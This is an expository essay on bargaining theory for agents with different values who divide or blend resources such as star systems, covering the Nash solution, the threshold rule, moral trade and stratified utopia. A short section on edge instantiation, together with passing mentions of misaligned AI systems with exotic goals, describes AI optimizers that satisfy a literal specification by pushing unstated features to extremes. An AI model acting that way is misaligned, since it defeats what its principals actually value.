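# Dividing Resources or Blending Outcomes When Agents with Different Values Bargain

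## Bargaining, utility and two ways to settle a difference in values

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how agents who could all gain from a deal, but want different things from it, might agree on one of the many possible deals. Its textbook cases mostly concern money and goods, but it applies just as well to agents who differ in their values, meaning what they would like the world to contain, and who want resources only as a means to that.

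Suppose party A wants bliss and gives no weight to wisdom, while party B wants wisdom and gives no weight to bliss. They are bargaining over 100 identical star systems. They could agree to a division, in which each party runs its share (the resources it controls after the division) by its own values. A would fill 50 systems with blissful beings, and B would fill the other 50 with wise ones. Or they could agree to a blend, in which the same resources serve both parties' values at once. They would then settle all 100 systems together with beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Under the division, each party places no value on the other's 50 systems. Under the blend, every system has some value to both parties, though perhaps none is quite what either would have built alone.

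The pairing of bliss and wisdom comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could still reach a very good future. In its example, hedonists care only about bliss, while objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them, and in this case care mainly about wisdom. A shared society of blissful and wise beings would be a "hybrid good", the essay's term for a use of a resource that produces value for both parties together. Brian Tomasik described the choice between the two kinds of deal earlier, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). He considered factions about to settle space, which could either each expand into their own portion of the universe or all spread one agreed "payload" uniformly. He saw a practical advantage in the common payload, since no faction could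 then cheat by colonizing more than its fair share.

### Utility functions and returns

Comparing such deals requires a measure of how much each party gets out of them. A utility function u assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximizes expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If a deal leads to outcome x with probability p and to outcome y otherwise, its expected utility is p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y). A deal like this, which leaves the outcome to chance with agreed odds, is called a lottery.

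None of this requires the agent to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that someone may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, in which case her utility function assigns the higher number to charity. A can likewise care about the bliss of beings it will never meet.

The numbers carry more information than a ranking, however. The same article has a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. If getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, then leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, against 5 for taking it, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she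 should leave it. The decision changes because the relative spacing between the numbers has changed. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, since adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change any preferences. For this reason there is no direct way to compare a utility of 10 for A with a utility of 10 for B.

When the outcomes are amounts of a resource, the spacing shows what kind of returns the party has. Each further unit adds as much utility as the one before if returns are linear, less if they are diminishing, and more if they are increasing. The table gives one example of each, all on scales from 0 to 100.

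| Star systems | Linear (x) | Diminishing (10√x) | Increasing (x²/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 87 | 56 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Diminishing returns are the familiar case. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a man the richer he is. It could therefore make sense, he argued, for a rich man but not a pauper to pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of winning 20,000.

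Bernoulli's example also shows how closely returns and attitudes to risk are connected. A fair coin toss for all 100 systems has an expected utility of 50 for every party in the table. A party with linear returns also values 50 systems for certain at 50, so it is indifferent between the two. A party with diminishing returns values the certain 50 systems at 71 and refuses the toss, while one with increasing returns values them at only 25 and prefers the toss. Tomasik describes an agent with increasing returns, who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size and would therefore prefer an even chance of all the matter within reach to a guarantee of half of it. He thinks such agents are rare.

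A satiable party is the opposite extreme. Its returns diminish so fast that a small share gives it nearly all it wants. Tomasik's example is an egoist who would like one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for backup, and who has use for far less than a hundred star systems.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. In this example, A and B would each get no star systems, so it is zero for both. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change to it could help one party without hurting another. A deal that gave each party 45 systems and left ten idle would be inefficient, because A could have the ten without hurting B. Among divisions of the systems between two parties with linear returns, a 50–50 split is efficient, but so is a 99–1 split, so efficiency alone settles very little about who gets what.

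In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein (2023) defines the general bargaining problem as a set of players, a feasible set containing every combination of utilities they could bring about, and a disagreement point. A bargaining solution is a function that takes the feasible set and the disagreement point and returns one point in the feasible set.

The best-known such function is due to the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Write u for A's utility from a deal and v for B's, and write u₀ and v₀ for their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains:

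(u − u₀) × (v − v₀)

with neither gain below zero.

Nash set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only maximizing the product of the parties' utility gains meets them all. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If the feasible set is symmetric between the parties, they should gain equally, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. If they would choose a certain deal from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. The solution should also not depend on the arbitrary units used to measure each party's utility.

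For the proof, we can set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose the units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point then has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the parties could use lotteries to reach every point on the straight line between it and (1, 1), and some point on that line close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1, contradicting the choice of (1, 1). The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two parties and has one side along the line u + v = 2. If that square were the set of options, efficiency and symmetry would single out (1, 1). Removing the options that are not in the real feasible set leaves (1, 1) available, so it remains the solution.

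Suppose that the star systems are all alike, that both parties have linear returns, and that the only possible deals are divisions. If A gets x systems, B gets 100 − x, and the product is x(100 − x). This is 900 when A has 90 systems and 2,400 when A has 60. It peaks at 2,500 when A has 50 (the derivative, 100 − 2x, is zero at x = 50), so each party gets half. Counting A's utility in units a thousand times smaller would multiply every product by a thousand and leave the peak where it was, so the result does not depend on any comparison between A's utility and B's. Nash likewise concluded that two bargainers whose utility is linear in money make the same profit.

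The solution determines the parties' utilities but not which deal produces them. A fair coin toss for all 100 systems also gives A and B an expected 50 each. Nash counted lotteries among the possible deals and remarked that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains. Tomasik observes that risk-neutral parties with entirely incompatible values are indifferent between a guaranteed split and a lottery with matching odds.

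The result depends on the disagreement point. In one of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means losing most habitats. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning an open contest, the disagreement point is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. Tomasik tabulates the product of the two sides' gains along an assumed curve of possible compromises, and it is highest at about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. The weaker side gains more from the deal than the stronger one, 14 against 8, but still ends up far behind. A and B therefore get equal halves as much because they start from equal positions as because their returns are linear.

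### Moral trade

Bargains over values can be as small as an agreement between two friends. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave that name to exchanges after which each party thinks, by its own moral view, that the world is better or its obligations are better met. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to help people in poor countries and does not think that animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either may end the arrangement at any time.

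Both think this is a good deal. Paul finds eating meat only slightly more convenient, and by giving it up he gets the poor several hundred dollars a year. Victoria already gave about $100 a year to such causes but would not have given 1 percent of her income for their sake alone. She now roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both gain because each can do something the other thinks is important while giving up little.

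Ord formally defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This excludes, for instance, two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign, because their charities' different needs make that exchange possible, whatever the directors' moral views.

Such cases raise a problem about the disagreement point. Ord discusses it as one of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and Paul has to believe that she would not have donated anyway. Neither can check this, and Paul may not even know what he would have done.

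The friends' bargain is structured more like a division than a blend. Paul's diet serves Victoria's cause and part of Victoria's income serves Paul's, and the bargain would work even if no meal or dollar served both causes. But a blend can also be a moral trade. A and B make such a trade if each gives up a claim to separate star systems in return for a shared society, and each thinks the result is better by its own values.

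### Edge instantiation

What a party gets from its share also depends on how well it can say what it wants. Anyone who hands a task to a powerful optimizer, such as an advanced AI system, must give it a stated goal, or specification, which may differ from what they value. Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimizer to choose extreme outcomes, in which whatever its specification leaves out is lost. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the control of AI, to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, replied that the best way to score well on such a goal would be to fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Smaller faces leave room for more of them, so maximizing their number means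 minimizing their size. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. This mechanism produces strange results systematically, not just now and then as bad luck or a vague instruction would.

The form of the deal determines what goes into the specification. After a division, the optimizer that runs A's 50 systems has a specification that covers only bliss. If A also cared about something it forgot to write down, no other party in that territory will insist on it. Under a blend, the specification has to satisfy B too, so the optimizer cannot give up wisdom for a little more bliss. This protects A only to the extent that B happened to ask for the things A left out.

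### Total returns and the yield of a single unit

Whether A and B do better with a division or a blend depends on two things that are easily confused. The first is how each party's utility grows with the total it gets, such as how much the ninetieth star system's worth of bliss adds for A compared with the first. This depends on the party's preferences, and the table of returns above describes it. The second is how much value a single unit of resource can produce for both parties. A star system could hold some amount of bliss if A alone designed it, some amount of wisdom if B alone did, or a mixture in between. The possible combinations of value for A and value for B form the unit's local trade-off curve. Its shape depends on what beings are possible, what resources they need to survive, and exactly what A and B count as bliss and wisdom.

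Answering one question does not answer the other. A might have linear returns to bliss while wise beings are just as capable of bliss as any others. Or A might be content with a handful of systems while every gain in wisdom reduces bliss by an equal amount.

Tomasik's example of ecologists and welfarists shows how the two can be confused. He supposes that a compromise could give each side 60 with certainty, where an evenly matched contest would give each an expected 50. He later attributes the gain to diminishing returns, since each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. This explains part of the example, because ecologists who care more about the diversity of species than the number of animals lose little when the numbers fall. But he also suggests that some ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals whose suffering is switched off when predators eat them. A robot deer is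 a single use of resources that gives both sides some of what they want, and it would do so even if the ecologists' returns were linear. On a graph of the two sides' utilities, both effects make the curve of possible compromises bulge outwards, so we can't tell from its shape alone how much each contributes.

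## With linear returns, each resource goes whole to one party

Bargaining is simplest to analyze when both parties have linear returns and each use of a resource serves only one of them. For example, a star system can produce bliss for A or wisdom for B, and using it for a blend of both gains nothing over splitting it between them. A and B therefore only have to settle who gets what.

### One homogeneous resource

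If all 100 systems are alike, it makes no difference which ones go to whom, so a deal can only settle how much each party gets. Moving one system from B to A adds a fixed amount to A's utility and subtracts a fixed amount from B's, however many systems each already has, so the best combinations of utilities lie on a straight line. Splitting every system in half would leave both parties exactly as well off as taking 50 whole systems each.

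Lotteries don't help either, since parties with linear returns value a chance p of everything the same as a sure share p. Tomasik uses this to simplify winner-take-all contests. If one faction has a chance p of winning and its rival has a chance 1 − p, we can treat them as if they already controlled two miniature universes, p and 1 − p times the size of the real one. Each faction then has a definite stock of every kind of resource, but they can gain from trade only if there is more than one kind.

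### The threshold rule

Now suppose that 50 of the systems have large, bright stars and the other 50 have small, dim ones. A's blissful beings use a lot of energy, so a bright system is worth 3 to A and a dim one only 1. B's beings grow wise slowly, and small stars burn for much longer, so a bright system is worth 1 to B and a dim one 2. If the parties split each kind equally, A gets 25 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 100 and B gets 25 × 1 + 25 × 2 = 75. A can then offer B a dim system for a bright one, and A gains 2 and B gains 1. They can repeat this trade until A has all the bright systems and B all the dim ones, which leaves A with 150 and B with 100.

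The general rule depends on the ratio of a resource's value to A to its value to B. In the example, this ratio is 3 for bright systems and 1/2 for dim ones. Suppose A holds some of resource 1, B holds some of resource 2, and the ratio is higher for resource 2. Let a unit of resource 1 be worth a₁ to A and b₁ to B, and a unit of resource 2 be worth a₂ to A and b₂ to B. If A trades a small amount s of resource 1 for an amount r of resource 2, A gains if r·a₂ is greater than s·a₁, and B gains if s·b₁ is greater than r·b₂. Both gain when the exchange rate r/s is greater than a₁/a₂ and less than b₁/b₂. Such a rate exists exactly when a₂/b₂ is greater than a₁/b₁, which is what we assumed.

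An efficient deal leaves no such swap open, so if we rank the resources by their ratios, A gets everything above some cut-off and B gets everything below it. The parties can split a resource only if its ratio is exactly at the cut-off. In *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2020) state this rule for burdens as well as goods. A burden both parties dislike goes to the one who minds it relatively less, and something one party likes and the other dislikes goes to the one who likes it. Between two parties, any allocation that follows the rule is efficient.

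Bargaining power affects only the cut-off. Every efficient deal maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, so each resource goes to whichever party has the higher weighted value for it. The cut-off is B's weight divided by A's. In the example, any cut-off between 1/2 and 3 produces the same deal, so the relative weights could change by up to a factor of six without affecting who gets each system. Using different units for either party's utility doesn't change the deal, because it multiplies all the ratios and the cut-off by the same factor.

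The rule assumes that each party values a bundle at the sum of what it would value each resource at separately. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi mention a garage as an exception, because it is worth more to someone who also gets the car. Similarly, if A's beings needed a planet to live on for every star that powers them, ranking stars and planets separately could give A a poor bundle.

### How many resources the parties must split

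Each pair of parties has its own cut-off, but even with many parties, only a few resources need to be split. If k parties hold parts of a resource, that counts as k − 1 sharings. Any efficient allocation among n parties can be replaced by one that gives each party the same utility and has at most n − 1 sharings. Two parties therefore never need to split more than one resource, and five never need more than four sharings, however many resources they divide. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove this for any mixture of goods and burdens, and credit an earlier paper by Bogomolnaia and colleagues with the result for goods alone.

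To see why it holds for goods, we can draw a line from each party to every resource it holds some of. If some of the lines form a closed loop, the parties on it can pass small amounts of their resources around the loop at exchange rates that leave them all exactly as well off as before. (If the rates left something over, someone could gain, so the allocation wouldn't have been efficient.) The parties can continue until one runs out of the resource it is passing along, which removes a line and breaks the loop. Repeating this removes every loop, and without loops, n parties and m resources can have at most n + m − 1 lines. Each of the m resources needs at least one line, which leaves at most n − 1 extra lines, each representing a sharing.

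Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, proves the same bound by linear programming. He fixes the utilities of all parties but one and maximizes the utility of the last. This gives n − 1 constraints for the fixed utilities and m more to ensure that every resource is used up. A linear program of this type always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero quantities than constraints, which here means at most n + m − 1 pieces. This proof doesn't require an efficient starting point. If each of n parties starts with 1/n of every resource, which can be very wasteful, they can still move to an allocation with at most n − 1 sharings that is at least as good for everyone. The bound can't be lower in general. If three parties with the same tastes divide two identical resources equally, each gets the equivalent of two thirds of a resource, so they have to split both.

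*On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (Zehavi and Leshem, 2014) gives an example in which two players bargain over three assets and end up splitting only one. The assets are worth 20, 20 and 30 to the first player and 100, 50 and 10 to the second. The players follow a step-by-step procedure associated with the game theorist Howard Raiffa. At each step, they find the best outcome for each player that leaves the other no worse off than at present, then move to the midpoint between those two outcomes. The first step gives each player half of every asset, for utilities of 35 and 80. The second raises these to 44.5 and 108.75. After the third, the second player has all of the first asset, the first player has all of the third, and they split the second, with 77.5 percent going to the first player and 22.5 percent to the second. This gives them utilities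 of 45.5 and 111.25, and no further change could help both. The Nash bargaining solution, assuming both get nothing if they fail to agree, splits the same asset 75 to 25.

In practice the parties often need fewer sharings than the theorem allows. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi studied 391 problems that users had entered themselves on Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions. Each problem had at most four people and ten items. For each one, they computed the smallest number of sharings that would allow an efficient and fair result. One of their standards of fairness was that each of the n people should get at least 1/n of the total by her own valuation. By this standard, about half of the two-person problems needed no sharing. Fewer than 20 percent of the three-person problems and 5 percent of the four-person problems needed the full n − 1.

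Differences in taste also make a fair division easier to compute. When the ratio of two parties' valuations is different for every resource, there are only m + 1 places to cut the ranking without splitting a resource, and checking them all is quick. If the parties have identical valuations, every allocation is efficient. Finding an equal one without splitting a resource then means dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same sum, which is a classic hard problem for long lists.

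### Adjusted Winner

Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed in the 1990s, applies the threshold rule to two people. Each person distributes 100 points over the items according to how much she wants them. Each item goes provisionally to whoever gave it more points. Whoever has more points then hands items over, starting with the one for which the ratio of the two valuations is closest to one, until both have the same number of points by their own valuations. The last item to move may have to be split.

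In Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's example, Alice values a farm at 4, a house at 2.5 and a car at 1, while Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. The table scales each person's values to total 100 points.

| Item | Alice's points | Bob's points | Alice's points ÷ Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 53.3 | 15.2 | 3.5 |
| House | 33.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Car | 13.3 | 60.6 | 0.2 |

Alice provisionally gets the farm and the house, for 86.7 points, and Bob gets the car, for 60.6. Because Alice is ahead, she gives Bob part of the house. If she keeps a fraction x of it, she has 53.3 + 33.3x points and Bob has 60.6 + 24.2(1 − x). These totals are equal when x is about 0.55, so Alice gets the farm and about 55 percent of the house, Bob gets the car and the rest of the house, and each ends up with nearly 72 points. If they had split every item evenly, each would have had 50.

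Other solutions change only how the house is divided, so Alice still gets the whole farm and Bob the whole car. If neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives Alice 95 percent of the house, which leaves her with 85 points and Bob with about 62. Adjusted Winner's equal outcome is in this case also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each party gains the same fraction of the most it could gain. The choice between the two solutions matters a good deal to Bob.

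A change in tastes, by contrast, can change the ranking. If Alice valued the house at 25 instead of 2.5, keeping the whole farm and sharing the house would no longer be efficient, because she and Bob would both gain if she gave him a fifth of the farm for another tenth of the house. She would give up 0.8 and gain 2.5, and he would give up 0.2 and gain 0.25.

### Planets, stars and distant galaxies

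Tomasik applies the same reasoning to a race between a faction that wants to maximize flourishing and one that wants to maximize paperclips. The paperclip faction needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel, while the flourishing faction mainly needs stars to power its simulations. Each could therefore trade away some of its expected winnings.

Suppose that each faction values all the resources it prefers at 10 and all the others at 1, and that the paperclip faction has only a 20 percent chance of winning. Without a deal, it can expect 2.2 out of a possible 11, and its rival can expect 8.8. If the paperclip faction gets all the planets and its rival gets all the stars, each has 10. This is also the Nash solution, even though the rival was four times as likely to win. The rival gains less from the deal, but it gives up only planets, which it values little. The factions would work in the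 same star systems rather than divide territory, with one taking the planets and the other the starlight. The deal would hold only as long as neither use interfered with the other.

The possible gain depends on how much the ratios differ. Suppose there are two kinds of resource, and A values all of the first kind k times as much as all of the second, while B values all of the second k times as much as all of the first. The table shows what each party gets, as a percentage of its utility from owning everything.

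| k | Each kind halved | Each kind whole to one party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |

Forethought lists four differences between parties that could sustain trade even in a technologically mature society. They might want different natural resources, such as rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions to preserve. Some might value the solar system above distant galaxies. Some might be less patient than others, in which case we can treat one galaxy in two eras as two resources and give the less patient party the earlier era. They might also have different attitudes to a risk that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. This last difference doesn't arise with linear returns, which make every party risk-neutral. The parties could still disagree about how likely the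 aliens are, but Forethought expects such disagreements to become rarer when everyone has superintelligent advice.

Forethought nevertheless thinks large mutual gains are especially unlikely between parties whose views are linear in resources and don't discount the future. The threshold rule suggests one reason. A party that wants as much bliss as possible and one that wants as much wisdom as possible may both want the resources that can run the most minds. If so, they rank star systems in nearly the same order with nearly the same spacing, k is close to 1, and they are left bargaining over the size of their shares. Forethought describes a similar "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other,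 although the two of them seem to have more in common.

Much therefore depends on whether parties with linear views need different physical resources as well as having different values. Tomasik's factions do, because steel and computation require different inputs, but two factions that both wanted computation for different purposes might need the same resources.

### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast based on this kind of trade. It divides human values into two clusters. Mundane values concern things like raising children, weekend parties and the admiration of peers. They give more weight to the near future than the far future, and human-scale quantities are enough to satisfy them. Exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, have linear returns to resources and give equal weight to all times and to simulated and physical worlds. If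 mundane values depend mostly on resources close to Earth, and exotic values mostly on the vastly larger resources far away, a trade can serve both. The universe would then be divided into shells. Close to Earth, people would lead recognizable lives without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, they would have longer lives, new bodies and virtual worlds. The outermost shells would consist of whatever arrangement of matter best serves our idealized values.

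A footnote to *Stratified Utopia* gives a numerical example of the trade. Under mundane values, all the nearby resources are worth 100 and all the distant ones are worth 1. Under exotic values, the worths are reversed. If each side starts with half of both, each has 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, each has 100 out of a possible 101. The opposite allocation would leave each with only 1. Nardo points out that both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions choose the allocation that gives each side 100.

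Nardo gives a stratified utopia a probability of about 5 percent, based on four premises:

| Premise | Nardo's probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values both have a comparable say | 50% |
| The two still want different resources at the time of the division | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

The product is 5.1 percent. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and the numbers easy to change. One reader complained that the essay started from an appealing future and then looked for arguments to support it. Nardo replied that the criticism was fair and gave a range of 5 to 10 percent.

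The threshold rule supports the first premise if agents with the different values bargain or trade in a market. Nardo extends it to war, arguing that each side would use most of its strength to get what it wanted most. This argument is much weaker, since the winner could take everything, and the same reader expected that it would. Nardo also considers a single ruler who holds both kinds of values, and an AI that carries out what humanity would want on reflection. Either would presumably use nearby resources for mundane values and distant ones for exotic values, much as a person divides a budget among several things.

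The second premise is stronger than the example needs. Suppose exotic values start with a share p of all resources, near and far, and mundane values start with the rest. With Nardo's numbers, the complete trade remains the Nash solution until p reaches about 98 percent. Above that, exotic values also get some of the resources near Earth. The starting shares can therefore be very unequal, though a value system that starts with everything has no reason to bargain. Nardo also worries about misaligned AI systems with exotic goals, whose demand for the stars would make them harder to obtain in trade.

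The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because the parties no longer gain from the trade if their ratios converge. Nardo describes several ways this could happen. Someone with modest wants might tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then pursue distant galaxies for a person who never cared about them. People might claim galaxies just to outrank their neighbors, although Nardo expects status to depend more on scarce land near Earth than on plentiful stars. People who talk at length with superintelligent advisers might stop seeing "here" and "now" as special. And if competition lasts long enough before the division, values that favor planning for the distant future might crowd out the others. However, the ratios might stay different because some attachments are to particular places. A copy in another galaxy can't satisfy a commitment to Jerusalem or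 the Ganges. The parties might also divide the universe early, before their values have had time to change.

Such attachments can cause trouble when two groups have them to the same place. Nardo concedes that some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and that others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it. If both groups value the site far above anything else, no amount of other land will settle the dispute.

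In a comment on *Stratified Utopia*, another reader predicted that many competing long-term value systems would also have to divide up the distant shells. These are the linear, undiscounted views that Forethought is doubtful about. Trade with mundane values might leave exotic values as a group with 99 percent of what they want, but it would not settle how bliss and wisdom should divide that 99 percent.

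The fourth premise has the lowest probability. Long-term contracts could make the division last, and so could weapons that favor defense, which would let each side fortify what it had. But an old agreement might not hold back the exotic side if it came to want Earth. Nardo also considers a division by time, in which the mundane side controls everything for the first million years and the exotic side controls everything afterwards. Patient parties would give up little by waiting. Nardo prefers a division by space, because under a division by time every sacred site would eventually change hands and people's distant descendants would have to make way for something else.

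Nardo's numbers also leave out one reason mundane values might be satisfied with so little. The footnote treats these values as linear, so they get 99 percent of what they want only because location matters to them. But Nardo also describes them as easily satisfied. If their returns diminish in this way, a small share would be enough even if all the galaxies were equally close.

### Do negotiators find these trades?

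Under the threshold rule, each side in an ordinary negotiation over several issues gives way completely on the issues it cares about less and wins completely on the ones it cares about more. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. Meeting in the middle on each issue corresponds to giving each party half of every kind of star system.

People often fail to see the opportunity. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie studied what negotiators believe about the other side's interests, using numerical estimates, rating scales and comments that negotiators made while thinking aloud. All three showed that people begin negotiating with a mistaken fixed-sum assumption, expecting any gain for one side to be an equal loss for the other. In terms of the threshold rule, they assume that k is 1. Many of them corrected this as they negotiated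 and found ways for both sides to gain. Those who missed or underestimated the potential for joint gains did worse.

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice when the two sides' interests were completely compatible, and settled for worse agreements as a result. This error appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-sum error, so correcting one may not correct the other. They also found that negotiators who learned about the other party's interests early earned more than those who learned about them late.

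Some people also reject the exchange rates on which the rule depends. Tomasik cites research, including Philip Tetlock's, which finds that offering people money to give up a value they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to concede it in return for another sacred value. Such people may still be able to bargain, but only over a narrower range of swaps.

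Forethought expects good trades to become much easier to find, because the parties could send enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates with plenty of time to look for them. This should help with the mistakes that Thompson and Hastie found, but it would not remove the temptation to lie. Suppose Alice knows Bob's points in the Adjusted Winner example. Instead of her true valuations, she reports 25 points for the farm, 25 for the house and 50 for the car. She still outbids Bob for the farm and narrowly outbids him for the house, but now she appears to be behind, so the procedure also gives her about a tenth of the car. By her true valuations, she ends up with 88 points instead of 72, while Bob falls to 55. A better procedure can't fully solve this problem because, as Segal-Halevi notes, no mechanism that makes honest reporting the best policy can guarantee both fairness and efficiency.

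## How diminishing returns change the shares

Under the threshold rule, each resource can go entirely to one party because a party with linear returns values the last unit as much as the first. When returns diminish, the last unit is worth less than the first, and the parties may agree on quite different shares even if every use of a resource still serves only one of them.

### Some of every kind

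A and B are again dividing 50 bright and 50 dim star systems. A still values a bright system three times as much as a dim one, but B now has exactly the opposite preference. With linear returns, A would still get all the bright systems and B all the dim ones.

Now let A's utility be 3 ln x + ln y, where x and y are the fractions it gets of the bright and dim systems and ln is the natural logarithm. B's utility has the same form with the weights swapped. Each additional bright system now adds less to A's utility than the one before, and the same is true of dim systems. If A held every bright system and no dim ones, it would value its first dim system far more than its last bright one. B would be in the opposite position, so both would gain from a swap.

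If the two utilities have equal weight, the best division of the bright systems maximizes 3 ln x + ln(1 − x). The derivative, 3/x − 1/(1 − x), is zero at x = 3/4. The same calculation applies to the dim systems with the roles reversed, so each party gets three quarters of the kind it prefers and one quarter of the other.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so we can't measure gains from a disagreement point at which A has nothing. The utility function x^0.75 × y^0.25 avoids this problem because it is zero when A has nothing. Its logarithm is the earlier function divided by four, so it otherwise ranks sure bundles in the same order as before. Since maximizing a product also maximizes the sum of its factors' logarithms, the Nash solution for two such parties is again three quarters and one quarter.

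A market would produce the same division. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2021) describes a model in which buyers with fixed budgets of artificial money compete for divisible goods. For a broad class of utility functions, the allocation at which demand equals supply maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. With equal budgets, this is the Nash solution for parties who get nothing if they disagree. A buyer with utility x^0.75 × y^0.25 spends three quarters of her budget on the first good whatever it costs. If A and B have a dollar each, A spends 75 cents on bright systems and B spends 25, so A gets three quarters of them.

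Diminishing returns also change how bargaining power affects the shares. If A's budget in the market doubles, its share of the bright systems rises from 75 to 86 percent and its share of the dim ones from 25 to 40 percent. With linear returns, doubling A's budget would change nothing, because A gets no dim systems until its budget is more than three times B's.

Both utility functions belong to a family that Goktas and colleagues write as (w₁x^ρ + w₂y^ρ)^(1/ρ). A's weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and ρ measures how easily one resource can replace the other. Under the Nash solution, each party gets a share s of its preferred resource, where s/(1 − s) = 3^(1/(1 − ρ)).

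| ρ | Share of the preferred kind | Share of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Approaching 0 (x^0.75 × y^0.25) | 75% | 25% |
| −1 | 63% | 37% |
| Approaching −∞ | 50% | 50% |

In the last row the two kinds are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

Slight curvature therefore makes little difference, and may make none. If the value of one more system of a given kind falls by less than a factor of three between the first and the last, A still prefers its last bright system to its first dim one, B still prefers its last dim system to its first bright one, and no swap helps both. *Extremes of the Edgeworth Box* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) explains that efficient deals can lie in the interior or at the corners of the Edgeworth box, the standard diagram for two parties exchanging two goods.

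Two parties with linear returns never need to split more than one kind of resource. This limit no longer holds when returns diminish steeply. With logarithmic returns, for example, the parties would split every one of a thousand kinds. Their settlements could then be mixed together throughout space. Each star system would still hold either A's blissful beings or B's wise ones, though from a distance the mixture might look like a blend.

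### A party that needs little

Suppose again that all 100 systems are alike. A has linear returns, while B wants only one civilization of sages, which needs just one system. If B gets half a system, the product of the gains is 99.5 × 0.5, or about 50. If it gets one system, the product is 99 × 1 = 99, and if it gets two, the product is 98 × 1 = 98. The Nash solution therefore gives B 1 percent of the systems, which is all it wants, and leaves A with 99 percent, which is nearly all A wants. An even split would give B 49 systems it has no use for.

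This deal hardly depends on bargaining power. The usual way to represent unequal power is to give the parties weights that add up to one, then use each party's weight as the exponent on its gain before multiplying the gains. Two linear parties then get shares equal to their weights. B, however, gets its one system with any weight of at least 1 percent, and has no use for more even with a weight of 99 percent.

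A party whose returns diminish faster gets a smaller share. Let B's utility be its share y raised to a power b, so that b = 1 is linear and b = 0.5 is the square root. If A's utility is linear and the two have equal bargaining power, the Nash solution gives B a share of b/(1 + b).

| b | B's share | B's utility (maximum 100) | A's utility (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 58 | 67 |
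| 0.1 | 9% | 79 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 95 | 99 |

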